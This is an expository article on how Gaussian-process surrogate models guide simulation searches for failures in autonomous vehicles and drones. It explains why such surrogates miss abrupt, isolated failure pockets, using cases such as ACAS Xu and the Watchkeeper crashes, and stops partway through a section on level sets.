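# Smooth surrogate models and abrupt failures in the testing of autonomous systems

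## How surrogate models guide the search for failures

In failure search, engineers look for scenarios in which an autonomous system fails. The system may be a self-driving car, an armed drone or an unmanned submarine. Most of the searching happens in simulation, but simulated runs still take time, so testers often fit a surrogate model to the runs they have completed. This is a statistical model that quickly predicts the results of runs not yet made, which helps testers decide what to run next. The usual surrogate, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar scenarios give similar results.

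### Why testers search in simulation

A vehicle without an operator has to cope with weather, terrain and traffic, and its testers have to check that it does. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that can vary, including visibility, currents, obstacles, bystanders, an adversary's actions and the number of friendly units nearby. It estimates that the number of combinations "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions".

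Live tests cover almost none of this. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017), which draws on work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that military ranges can carry out very few of them. The Department of Defense therefore advises test teams to start with large batches of cheap simulations and save the expensive, realistic tests for the conditions identified in simulation. A test that the system will obviously pass or fail yields little useful evidence.

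A simulated underwater mission can last several hours, and some autonomy software cannot run faster than real time. In 2017, Mullins and colleagues built a test case in which a vehicle crosses a two-kilometre area with three square obstacles in it. Each obstacle could shift east or north, which makes six parameters. A grid with only ten values per parameter would contain a million scenarios, and at one hour per run, a single computer would need more than a century to run them all.

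### One vehicle and one obstacle

Suppose an underwater vehicle must pass one obstacle on the way to its waypoint, and the tester varies only the obstacle's east and north position. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that the chosen parameters and their ranges can produce, which here is the patch of seabed where the obstacle may stand. Each run gets a score, such as the closest distance between vehicle and obstacle. The tester also sets a threshold, say 10 metres, below which the run counts as a failure, and the resulting pass or fail is called the verdict.

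Many missions need more than two classes of outcome. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) judged separately whether their simulated vehicle completed its mission and whether it stayed safe. With navigation drift, three runs of the same scenario produced a complete success, a safe run that missed part of the mission, and a completed mission that broke a safety rule. Each of these classes is a performance mode. The performance boundary is the part of scenario space where a small change in the scenario changes the performance mode.

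A very small change in a scenario can alter the vehicle's behaviour. In one mission described by Mullins and colleagues, the vehicle hits an obstacle whose east coordinate is 0.80 on the map's scale. When the obstacle is at 0.79, the vehicle has room to avoid it, but then estimates that it lacks the fuel to go around a larger obstacle and turns for the recovery point without reaching its waypoint. Two neighbouring scenarios like these are worth a day of testing on the range because they differ in little besides what changed the vehicle's behaviour.

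Testers usually derive a run's verdict, success or failure, from numerical measurements. The 2019 simulation recorded continuous values, such as the distance to each waypoint and the time taken, and a tree of thresholds and logical conditions turned them into successes and failures. A tester therefore often has both a score and a verdict for every run, and the standard method fits the surrogate to the score.

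### The adaptive loop

The search alternates between running the simulator and updating the surrogate:

1. The tester spreads a first set of runs over the scenario space, at random or by a fixed plan.
2. The software fits the surrogate to the scores of all completed runs.
3. An acquisition rule, which is a formula that turns the surrogate's predictions into the choice of the next scenario, gives every candidate scenario a value. The software picks the candidate with the highest value.
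4. The simulator runs that scenario and returns its score.
5. The software adds the new score to the data and refits the surrogate. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.
6. The search stops when the budget of runs is gone, or when further runs no longer move the predicted boundary by much.

Some testers choose one scenario at a time, and others choose a batch so that many computers can work at once. They may use the finished search to map the conditions in which the system is safe, estimate how often it fails, or draw up a short list of scenarios for live testing. Mullins (2018) reports in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* that boundary scenarios from such a search, made with the naval test tool RAPT, became field tests of an underwater vehicle at the Keyport naval test facility.

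The alternative is a space-filling design, which chooses all the scenarios without using any test results. A Latin hypercube of 100 runs divides each parameter's range into 100 equal slices and puts exactly one run in each. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which later points fill the gaps between earlier ones, so a tester can stop almost anywhere in the list and still have an even spread. Both designs are simple and assume nothing about how the system behaves, but they put most runs far from any boundary, where the verdict was not in doubt. Researchers use them as a baseline for adaptive search, and testers often use one for step 1.

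### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives each untested scenario x a predicted mean score m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which measures the prediction's uncertainty. Together they define a normal distribution over the score the simulator would return.

The one-obstacle case makes an easy picture if only the east position varies. Put that position along the bottom of a graph and the closest distance up the side. Five completed runs are five dots. The Gaussian process draws a smooth curve through the dots, which is the mean, and a shaded band around the curve, whose width is proportional to the standard deviation. At each dot the band shrinks to nothing, since a simulator without randomness would return the same score again. Between dots it swells, and it is widest in the largest gaps. (Where currents or sensor noise make repeated runs differ, the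 modeller adds a noise term, and the band keeps some width even at the dots.)

The shape of the curve and band between the dots depends on the kernel, the function that says how strongly the scores of two scenarios are assumed to be correlated. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, use the most familiar one:

k(x, x′) = τ² exp( −½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ² )

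Here xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the values of parameter j in the two scenarios, and τ² sets how much scores vary overall. The length-scale ℓⱼ sets how far apart two scenarios can be in parameter j and still be expected to have similar scores. If two scenarios differ in only one parameter, their scores have a correlation of 0.61 at a difference of one length-scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. For example, if the length-scale for the obstacle's east position is 50 metres, the tester can learn a good deal from a run with the obstacle at 200 metres about a run at 220 metres, but almost nothing about one at 350 metres.

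The software normally chooses the values of τ and ℓⱼ that make the observed scores most probable. If scores change slowly from run to run, the fitted length-scales are long, and the surrogate's uncertainty bands stay narrow even across wide gaps between tested scenarios. This kernel also uses a single length-scale per parameter across the whole scenario space, including both open water and narrow channels.

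### Three acquisition rules

The simplest rule sends the next run to the scenario with the **maximum standard deviation**:

a(x) = s(x)

A rule that uses only the surrogate's uncertainty ignores the predicted mean, so it treats a scenario near the threshold the same as an equally uncertain one far above it. Mullins and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such a rule ends up sampling the space evenly, much like a space-filling design. Their own rule combined the uncertainty with the steepness of the predicted mean, since a steep slope may mark a boundary.

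The **straddle rule** looks for the threshold t:

a(x) = 1.96 s(x) − |m(x) − t|

The first term increases with the surrogate's uncertainty, and the second subtracts the distance between the predicted score and the threshold. The number 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. So a(x) is positive exactly when the threshold falls inside the surrogate's 95% band, which means the verdict is still in real doubt.

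**Probability of improvement** goes after the failures themselves:

a(x) = Φ( (t − m(x)) / s(x) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The rule comes from optimisation, where t is the best score so far and the formula gives the chance of beating it. When t is the failure threshold instead, the formula gives the chance that the run will fail.

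An invented example shows how far the rules can disagree. The threshold is 10 metres and the surrogate has made predictions for three candidate scenarios:

| Candidate | Mean m(x) | Standard deviation s(x) | Straddle value | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 m | 20 m | −10.8 | 0.6% |
| B | 14 m | 8 m | 11.7 | 31% |
| C | 4 m | 4 m | 1.8 | 93% |

Maximum standard deviation selects A, the straddle rule selects B and probability of improvement selects C. Each rule has its uses, so testers sometimes combine them. *Virtual testing of ADAS in a statistically defined operational design domain* (Mořkovský, 2026) combines three rules to test a simulated emergency brake under varying speed, visibility and road friction. One rule selects the most uncertain scenarios, another refines the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios, and the third prioritises likely failures.

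All three rules rely only on the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate predicts a mean well within the safe range and a small standard deviation for a scenario that in fact fails, none of them will prioritize testing it.

### Why the method spread

Surrogate models greatly reduce the number of simulations needed when the response is smooth. Gong and colleagues studied a car that must slow down when another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. The scenario is described by the initial gap and the speed at which the gap changes, and the score is the smallest gap over the next ten seconds. The score changes gradually with these two parameters because a single equation governs how the simulated car speeds up and brakes. Accidents occurred in about 0.15% of cut-ins, with each kind of cut-in weighted by how often it appears in recorded traffic.

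In an easy test case with two parameters and one simple equation, the search began with 16 random runs and then added runs one at a time, each chosen to reduce uncertainty about the accident rate. After 83 runs in total, 70% of repeated searches came within 10% of the true rate. An earlier method, importance sampling, draws more heavily from dangerous regions and corrects for the bias afterwards. It took 121 runs to meet the same criterion and needed a fast approximate simulator as a guide. Plain random sampling would take roughly 70,000 runs, according to the standard formula for estimating a proportion.

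Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, tested the approach in a setting closer to industrial practice, at the self-driving car company Waymo. They started with 44,911 recorded driving segments, each replayed 32 times in the simulator. They scored each segment by a low-end estimate of the time to collision over its replays, and set the threshold so that 1% of the segments, about 450, counted as failures. A neural network had compressed the description of each segment into 12 numbers, which served as the scenario parameters.

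The search used the equivalent of 20 full evaluations on random segments, then 15 more in each of two adaptive batches. It could also run partial evaluations, which used only 5 of the 32 replays and so took less computation but were noisier. The fitted Gaussian process then guided a larger draw of about 2,250 segments towards those it predicted were likely to be failures. That draw contained 51% of all the failures, compared with 5% for a random draw of the same size.

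Most of this improvement in finding failures came from simply having a surrogate that could rank untested segments, rather than from the acquisition rule. Without the quick evaluations the figure was 39%, and a Gaussian process trained on purely random runs, also without them, reached 37%. The acquisition rule mattered more for estimating the failure rate, where it cut the variance about sixfold, though with a wide margin of error. Sinha and colleagues also note that the method needs a real-valued score and is much less useful when a run returns only pass or fail.

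A surrogate-guided search can work even when the score changes abruptly. One test function in the 2017 trials by Mullins and colleagues consisted of flat plates with sudden steps between them. Their Gaussian-process search covered nearly all of the edges in less than half the runs that a Latin hypercube needed, although going from two parameters to three greatly increased the number of runs. But the plates were large, so a modest number of widely spread initial runs would land on many of them and show that their scores differed.

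A small failure region gives no such hint. The first runs can fall all around it and pass. A surrogate that assumes similar scenarios have similar results will then predict a pass for everything in between, even if the score drops abruptly below the threshold between two passing runs.

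## How decision logic produces abrupt and isolated failures

An autonomous vehicle chooses between behaviours as it moves, such as surveying an area, avoiding an obstacle, transmitting its data or heading home. A small difference in fuel, distance or time can change which one it chooses, so two nearly identical scenarios can end with very different scores. A failure that depends on several such choices at once may occupy only a tiny part of the scenario space, surrounded by passing scenarios.

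### Switching between control modes

A control mode is the behaviour that the autonomy is executing at a given moment, such as survey, avoid or return home. Suppose that a vehicle decides once, halfway through its mission, whether to carry on to the waypoint or return home. Let g(x) be the fuel it has left in scenario x minus the fuel it estimates it will need. The score is then a function in two pieces:

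y(x) = f₁(x) if g(x) ≥ 0 (the vehicle carries on)

y(x) = f₂(x) if g(x) < 0 (the vehicle returns home)

Both pieces can be smooth and still have different values where g(x) = 0. If they do, the score jumps by the difference between f₁(x) and f₂(x) when the condition changes.

For example, suppose the score is the vehicle's closest distance to the waypoint, and an obstacle forces a longer detour the further east it stands. With the obstacle at 499 metres, the vehicle has slightly more fuel than it needs and passes within 5 metres of the waypoint. With the obstacle at 501 metres, the vehicle has slightly less than it needs, so it turns for home while still 400 metres away. The fuel estimate barely changes, but the score rises from 5 to 400.

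A longer mission contains many decisions, which can be described in the same way, with y(x) = fᵢ(x) wherever scenario x meets the i-th set of switching conditions. Each set corresponds to one sequence of control modes, such as survey, avoid, survey, return home. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow about a million sequences, although many may never occur. Scores usually change gradually among scenarios that share a sequence. Some switches between modes also cause no jump in the score. If a vehicle enters its avoidance mode with a very gentle turn, the two functions meet at the boundary, and only the score's rate of change differs.

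In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins ran 40,000 scenarios of an underwater mission ten times each. The scenarios differed in start time and in the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area. The simulated tide peaked between 2 and 3 a.m. A vehicle facing this current could turn back early if it calculated that it lacked the fuel to overcome the current, so its closest distance to the survey area was suddenly much larger than at other times. In one such scenario, number 35775, the vehicle was equally likely to return safely or hit an obstacle on the way home. Small errors in its position estimate were enough to change its decision.

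### Rules that override one another

The largest mission in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* sends a vehicle into a three-kilometre square. It has to survey three areas in order, surface in a transmission area during a set time window, and reach a recovery point. It must also avoid obstacles and stay out of a no-go area. The autonomy recalculates the priority of each behaviour at every time step, using rules such as these:

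- Obstacle avoidance always has the highest priority.
- Transmission overrides survey.
- Returning home overrides both survey and transmission, once the mission is complete or the vehicle lacks the fuel to complete it.
- If the battery level is critical, returning home also overrides the rule against entering no-go areas.

Each rule makes sense separately, but together they mean that a vehicle with a nearly empty battery will cross a no-go area that lies between it and the recovery point. Mullins deliberately gave the vehicle poor decision-making so that all combinations of mission and safety results would occur often enough to study. The number of failures therefore does not indicate how often a finished vehicle would fail.

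A search of this mission found two neighbouring scenarios, 250888 and 565496, with opposite results. In 250888 the vehicle stays safe but does not finish its mission. In 565496 it finishes the mission but breaks a safety rule. Mullins traces the difference to the time allowed for transmission:

1. In both scenarios the vehicle uses up fuel trying to find a way around two barriers, then leaves for the transmission area.
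2. In 565496 the transmission window is shorter, so the vehicle leaves the barriers earlier.
3. This saves enough fuel to survey all three areas.
4. Afterwards the vehicle cannot find its way out from between the barriers and the no-go area.
5. Time and fuel run down until the return rule overrides the no-go rule, and the vehicle crosses the forbidden area to reach the recovery point.

A tester would have had little reason to connect the length of a transmission window with a no-go violation much later in the mission. But the two scenarios are not a controlled experiment, because the positions of the minor obstacles and the no-go area also differ. Mullins singled out the transmission window by elimination.

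Two rules also interact in the pair of scenarios from Mullins and colleagues, where moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 changes the outcome from a collision to an early return. The move gives the vehicle enough room for its avoidance rule to work, so the vehicle continues until its fuel rule ends the mission.

Getting stuck at a barrier can be just as abrupt, even if no rule switches. The simulated vehicle steers by a potential field, in which the waypoint pulls it forward and obstacles push it away. Both forces change smoothly with position, but in front of a wide barrier they can cancel out and leave the vehicle stuck. In another pair of scenarios from the dissertation, the vehicle follows identical paths until it reaches a barrier. In one scenario it gets around the barrier and completes everything safely, and in the other it never gets past and fails on both mission and safety. Nearly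 identical runs can therefore end differently even under a smooth steering law, because a dividing line in front of the barrier separates paths that go around it from paths that do not.

### Neural networks that choose between commands

A neural network can produce the same kind of jump without any written rules. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This function, max(0, z), has a corner at zero but is continuous. Combining such functions cannot introduce a break, so the outputs of a ReLU network change continuously with its inputs.

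The abrupt change happens when the software turns those outputs into a choice. If a network scores "turn left" at 0.501 and "turn right" at 0.499, the aircraft turns left, and a shift of 0.002 from the first score to the second reverses the turn. A threshold has the same effect, for example in an emergency brake that operates only when a network rates an obstacle as more than 90% likely.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a popular test case for research on such networks. Its developers first computed a very large table of rules, which later work compressed about a thousandfold into 45 ReLU networks. Bak and Tran (2022) studied how these networks behave in flight in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Once a second, the system picks a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.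 That network then selects one of five advisories: no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second.

Each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which is part of the next input, so the effects of a single flipped advisory can grow. If two drones leave the same point at 800 feet per second, one in a strong left turn and the other in a strong right turn, they are about 4,100 feet apart after ten seconds. The threshold for a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance of 500 feet. Feedback can also correct a small difference, for instance when the system reverses its advice a second later, so many flipped advisories will not change the test result.

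Bak and Tran's model of the flight makes the separate pieces easy to see. Let s₁ be the starting positions and velocities of both aircraft, and let the matrix A(c) move them forward by one second under advisory c. After n seconds their state is

sₙ₊₁ = A(cₙ) … A(c₂) A(c₁) s₁

For a fixed sequence of advisories, the final state is a linear function of the starting state, so it has no jumps. But that function is a product of matrices that depend on the advisories, so if one advisory changes, a different linear function determines the final state.

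Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder aircraft that flies in a straight line at a constant speed. They searched backwards from a collision. After dividing all possible collision states into small boxes, they calculated which states one second earlier could have led to each box, and repeated the step until the aircraft were out of the system's range. They rounded the networks' inputs to keep the calculation manageable, then ran the original networks from the starting points they found. This usually produced a near mid-air collision in less than a minute of computing.

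In one of these encounters, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the drone. The software records this bearing as an angle that wraps from −180 to 180 degrees, so a tiny movement can make the network's input jump from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause of the collision.

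Random simulation found far fewer failures. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million runs averaged about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 runs. When the aircraft also had to reach the same altitude at the right moment, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in Bak and Tran's 150 million runs. In those collisions, the drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964. Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs was always safe at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They did not map the outlines of the failure regions, so the results show that collisions are rare and easy to overlook, but not how many separate regions there are.

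### Jumps, steep slopes and pass marks

A failing scenario can lie next to a passing one whether or not the score jumps between them. If the score jumps, the difference remains however close together the two scenarios are on either side of the jump. If the score is steep but continuous, it can change by the same amount over a short distance, but the difference shrinks towards zero as the scenarios get closer. The score may also change only gently but cross the tester's pass mark, so that a small difference produces opposite verdicts.

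*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* gives an example of a pass mark. An underwater vehicle has to place a sensor within 50 metres of its target, or the mission fails. The error varies randomly, but its average grows steadily as the current gets stronger. As the current increases from 3 to 7 metres per second, the chance of failure rises from 0 to 1, although the vehicle's behaviour does not change at the 50-metre limit.

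A tester can tell these cases apart by running pairs of scenarios closer and closer to the boundary. The table shows the difference in score between the two scenarios of each pair in an invented example, where every pair contains one pass and one failure and the steep slope is 2 metres wide:

| Distance between scenarios | True jump | Steep slope | Pass mark on a gentle slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 300 | 300 | 4 |
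| 4 m | 300 | 300 | 2 |
| 2 m | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 1 m | 300 | 150 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 m | 300 | 75 | 0.25 |

The steep slope looks exactly like a jump until the scenarios are less than 2 metres apart. Searches with many parameters may never find scenarios that close together. In the large underwater mission, which has 18 parameters, a distance of 0.01 on the search's normalised scale could mean a shift of about 150 metres in the position of a barrier or 13 minutes in the transmission time. The paired scenarios in that mission are too far apart to show whether there is a true jump, so the evidence for one comes mainly from the vehicle's known rules.

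Random variation makes the test harder because the tester has to repeat each scenario and look at the spread of scores. Sensor placements scatter around one average, but the runs of scenario 35775 fall into two groups because the vehicle either continues or turns back. Mission success obscured this jump, varying less than in some other scenarios, while the closest distance to the survey area varied sharply. Mullins concluded that pass or fail results alone could not have revealed the boundary where the vehicle turns back.

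### Why failures can form small pockets

A failure pocket is a small failure region that has passing scenarios all around it and no connection to other failure regions. Decision rules can create one when a failure needs several conditions at once. Suppose that a vehicle fails only if the current is strong, the battery is low, the no-go area lies on the route home and the transmission window opens late. If each condition holds in 10% of the scenario space, and the four are independent, they all hold in

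0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of it. Random testing would need an average of 10,000 runs to find the first failure. After 1,000 runs, there would still be a 90% chance of having found none, and a tester who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one would need about 30,000.

The pocket need not be narrow in any single parameter. If each of the four conditions covers a tenth of one parameter's range, the pocket is a four-dimensional box that spans a tenth of the range in every direction. It is isolated because the vehicle passes the test if any one of the conditions does not hold. A tester who starts from a scenario in which none of the conditions hold, and varies at most three of the four parameters in each test, will never find the pocket.

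If the four conditions affect the outcome only through a rule that needs all of them, a scenario that meets three may score as well as one that meets none. A search may then find no trend in the surrounding scores that leads to the pocket. If each condition made the outcome slightly worse, the scores would worsen gradually toward the pocket, and a search could follow them.

In practice the conditions may not be independent. Some combinations are impossible, and others are more common than you would get by multiplying the individual probabilities, because one cause produces several of the conditions. If all four always occurred together, the failure region would cover 10% of the space. A single rule can also create several separate failure regions. For example, with two strong tides a day, the failing start times would form two groups with hours of safe start times between them. If any one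 of the four conditions were enough to cause a failure, about 34% of the space would fail, and a few random runs would probably reveal the problem.

### A drone that registered a landing in mid-air

On 16 October 2014, a British Army Watchkeeper surveillance drone crashed on its approach to West Wales Airport. Its computer had wrongly registered the drone as being on the ground and pitched it downwards, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, which summarises the official inquiry.

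The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), which deals with a second crash a year later, explains the landing logic. The designers had decided against a mechanical switch on the main wheels, partly because such switches had sometimes failed on an earlier drone and partly because rough landing strips could damage them. The computer instead registers a "ground touch" when three conditions hold:

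1. The drone is in its automatic landing sequence.
2. The laser altimeters have measured a height below 1 metre, which opens a time window for detecting the touchdown.
3. The difference between pitch rate and vertical acceleration exceeds a threshold. In a normal landing, the main wheels hit the ground with a jolt and the nose then drops.

After checking for a bounce, the computer pushes the nose down so that the front wheel grips, and sets the engine to idle. These actions are right on a runway but will crash a drone that is still in the air.

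The height condition also has an exception. The crew can select a master override, which tells the drone to continue its approach despite problems that would normally make it abort. If the computer then finds a fault in the laser altimeters or a disagreement between them late in the approach, it ignores both and opens the window at 20 metres instead of 1. The extra height allows for GPS errors, but it also means a gust well above the runway can produce the movement the computer treats as a sign of touchdown.

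FlightGlobal reported that the crew in the 2014 crash were worried about how the laser altimeters would perform over a wet runway and selected the master override. Turbulence then led the computer to register a touchdown that had not happened.

A false touchdown at 15 metres requires a landing approach, the override, an altimeter problem and a violent enough movement, all at the same time. Each can occur without causing a crash. But they are not independent, because wet and windy weather can disturb the drone and also give the crew a reason to distrust the altimeters. Multiplying their separate frequencies would therefore make the accident seem less likely than it was.

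The logic could fail without any component malfunctioning. International Business Times UK's *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* quotes the finding that the computer functioned "as designed but not as intended". Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the head of the Defence Safety Authority, called the logic "not fit for purpose".

The second drone crashed at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the inquiry panel warned that the flawed logic still carried "an undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would lead to a false ground touch. To show that, testers would have to rule out combinations of conditions that had not yet caused an accident.

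## Why a Gaussian process is confident where it has resolved nothing

When all the runs around a failure pocket have passed, a Gaussian process usually predicts that the pocket passes too, with a very small standard deviation. This is partly because the formula for the standard deviation does not use the scores, and partly because fitting the length-scale to passing runs tends to produce a long one.

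### The formulas behind the curve and the band

Suppose the tester has completed n runs. For an untested scenario x, the Gaussian process gives

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the column of n scores. μ is the prior mean, the score that the modeller expects before any run, and y − μ subtracts it from every score.
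- k(x, x) is the variance at x before any run, which is τ² for the kernel given earlier.
- k(x) is a column of n numbers, the covariances between x and each completed run. The kernel supplies them.
- K is an n-by-n matrix with the covariance between every pair of completed runs.
- σ² is the variance of the noise term, and is zero for a simulator without randomness. I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds σ² along the diagonal of K.
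- ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ inverts a matrix.

The product (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x) gives each completed run a weight. Runs close to x get more weight, and two runs close to each other share their weight because they provide nearly the same information. The mean is μ plus the weighted sum of each score's difference from μ. The variance is τ² minus the part that the completed runs account for.

The scores y appear in the mean but not in the variance, so with a fixed kernel the standard deviation depends on where the tester has made runs and not on their scores. A run reduces the uncertainty around it by the same amount whether it passes easily or ends in a collision. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, warn that the variance can be a poor guide to the real error if the kernel does not suit the response.

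Search software uses this property when it assembles a batch of scenarios to run at once. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes the procedure. After adding each scenario, the software updates the standard deviation as if that run were complete, but leaves the mean unchanged until the real scores arrive. If the kernel is fixed, a tester using the maximum standard deviation rule could list every scenario before the first run.

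### A pocket between two passing runs

In a simple example, the scenarios lie on a line from 0 to 1. The tester has made eleven runs, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and each scored 1. A run fails if its score is below 0. The prior mean is 1, the prior standard deviation τ is 1, and the simulator is deterministic. The kernel is the one given earlier, the squared-exponential kernel. A failure pocket stretches from 0.43 to 0.47, midway between the runs at 0.4 and 0.5.

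Every score equals the prior mean, so y − μ is zero and the predicted mean is 1 everywhere, including inside the pocket. To find the standard deviation at the pocket's centre, take just the two neighbouring runs. Let a be the correlation between the centre and either neighbour, and ρ the correlation between the neighbours:

a = exp(−0.05² / 2ℓ²)

ρ = exp(−0.1² / 2ℓ²)

Each neighbour gets the weight a/(1 + ρ), which makes the variance

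s² = 1 − 2a²/(1 + ρ)

The result depends heavily on the length-scale ℓ:

| | ℓ = 0.3 | ℓ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation a | 0.98621 | 0.60653 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.94596 | 0.13534 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.020 | 0.593 |
| Distance from the mean to failure | 51 standard deviations | 1.7 standard deviations |
| Straddle value, 1.96s − 1 | −0.96 | +0.16 |
| Chance of failure | effectively zero | 4.6% |

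Both columns use the same runs and scores. With the long length-scale, the straddle value is close to −1, the lowest possible for a scenario with this mean. With the short length-scale, the 95% band reaches below the threshold, so the verdict still counts as uncertain.

Including the next completed run on each side in the calculation widens the difference. The standard deviation at ℓ = 0.3 falls from 0.020 to 0.0014, which puts failure about 700 standard deviations away. At ℓ = 0.05 it falls only from 0.593 to 0.587, because the extra runs are three length-scales from the pocket's centre.

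Since the mean is 1 everywhere, all three acquisition rules rank the scenarios by standard deviation alone. They fill the least explored gaps first, and nothing distinguishes the gap that contains the pocket from the others. If some other part of the scenario space has scores near the threshold, the straddle rule and probability of improvement will choose scenarios there instead.

### Why passing runs lead to a long length-scale

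Choosing the length-scale that makes the observed scores most probable, as the software normally does, is known as maximum likelihood. For a simulator without randomness, the quantity to maximise is

log p(y) = −½ (y − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − μ) − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

The first term penalises a kernel that fits the scores badly. The second depends on the determinant of K, which measures how wide a range of score patterns the kernel allows. A short length-scale lets the scores vary independently, so it spreads probability over many patterns, while a long one concentrates probability on patterns in which neighbouring runs have similar scores.

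With flat scores equal to the prior mean, the first term is zero for every length-scale and only the determinant matters. For two runs, det K = 1 − ρ². This is 0.105 at ℓ = 0.3 and 0.982 at ℓ = 0.05, so the scores are about three times as probable under the long length-scale. For all eleven runs,

det K = (1 − ρ²)¹⁰ (1 − ρ⁴)⁹ (1 − ρ⁶)⁸ … (1 − ρ²⁰)

and the ratio grows to about 6 × 10¹⁴. Nor does the preference stop at 0.3. As the length-scale increases, ρ approaches 1, the determinant approaches zero and the likelihood rises without limit.

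Karvonen and Oates (2022) proved a more general result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*. Their theorem covers Matérn kernels, a common family that can also describe rougher responses. If all the scores differ from the prior mean by the same constant, which may be zero, the best-fitting length-scale is infinite, even with only two runs. The surrogate then predicts a single value for each untested scenario, with no uncertainty.

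They also checked several likely remedies. Estimating the prior mean from the data does not help, nor does fitting τ together with the length-scale. Cross-validation that tests each run against a prediction from the others has the same flaw. Adding a noise term makes the fit more stable, but in their numerical tests the length-scale was still infinite when the noise term was large enough. A prior distribution on the length-scale keeps it finite, but the answer then depends on the modeller's choice of prior.

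Real scores are seldom perfectly flat. An obstacle's distance changes a little from run to run, and this variation keeps the fitted length-scale finite. Pramanick and Karvonen studied smooth responses with one parameter. If such a response contains no variation above some maximum frequency, the fitted length-scale grows at least in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of runs. This lower limit rises by only about 40% between 100 runs and 10,000, but it grows without bound and holds wherever the runs lie.

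A response with a pocket is not smooth, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But as long as every run has missed the pocket, the scores are the same as a smooth response without one would have given, so the software will fit the same length-scale.

### When a run lands in the pocket

Suppose the tester runs a test at 0.45 and it scores −1. The search has found the failure, but the surrogate now has to fit scores of 1, −1 and 1 across a tenth of the line. Its predictions depend on the settings.

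If the length-scale stays at 0.3 and there is no noise term, the mean must pass through every score. A curve this smooth can fall by 2 and recover so quickly only if it swings too far elsewhere. The predicted mean at 0.55 is 4.2 when calculated from the new run and the two nearest runs on each side, but the real score there is 1. The standard deviation there is below 0.001, because a surprising score does not widen the band. Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, describe such swings as the Gibbs phenomenon, which arises when smooth functions approximate a discontinuous one. They note that nearly all approximation methods become less efficient when the output jumps.

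A noise term removes the swings because the curve no longer has to pass through every score. With a noise variance of 0.1 and the same five runs, the predicted mean at 0.45 is 0.49. The surrogate treats most of the drop as random variation and predicts a pass for the scenario that just failed. Betti and colleagues also warn that smooth kernels tend to blur a jump and put the boundary in the wrong place.

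The software may also refit the length-scale. When predicted from only the two neighbouring scores, the new score is about 100 standard deviations from its prediction at ℓ = 0.3, but only 3.4 at ℓ = 0.05. One failing run is enough to reverse the very strong preference for the long length-scale. But the new length-scale applies across the whole scenario space, so the uncertainty rises even where the score hardly changes. At ℓ = 0.05, the straddle value is positive in the middle of every gap in the example.

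Closing those gaps takes many more runs. To reach a given standard deviation, the tester must space the runs in proportion to the length-scale, so a length-scale one-sixth as long needs about six times as many runs on a line. If the length-scale is one-sixth as long in every parameter, the tester needs 36 times as many runs with two parameters and about 47,000 times as many with six. A kernel whose length-scale varies from place to place could confine the extra runs to the area around the jump.

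Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams (2018) encountered the same difficulty in *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces*. They wanted to predict how long a simulated heart cell's electrical pulse lasts when a drug blocks some of the cell's channels. With enough blocking, the cell either never fires or never recovers, so the output jumps. They judged a standard Gaussian process unsuitable and called modelling discontinuous functions with Gaussian processes largely an open problem.

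### Edges where no scenario scores the threshold

A jump also changes the target of the search. The level set of a score is the set of scenarios whose score equals the threshold. A continuous score cannot go from 1 to −1 without passing through the threshold of 0, so the edge of the failure region lies on the level set. The straddle rule relies on this when it selects scenarios whose predicted mean is near the threshold.

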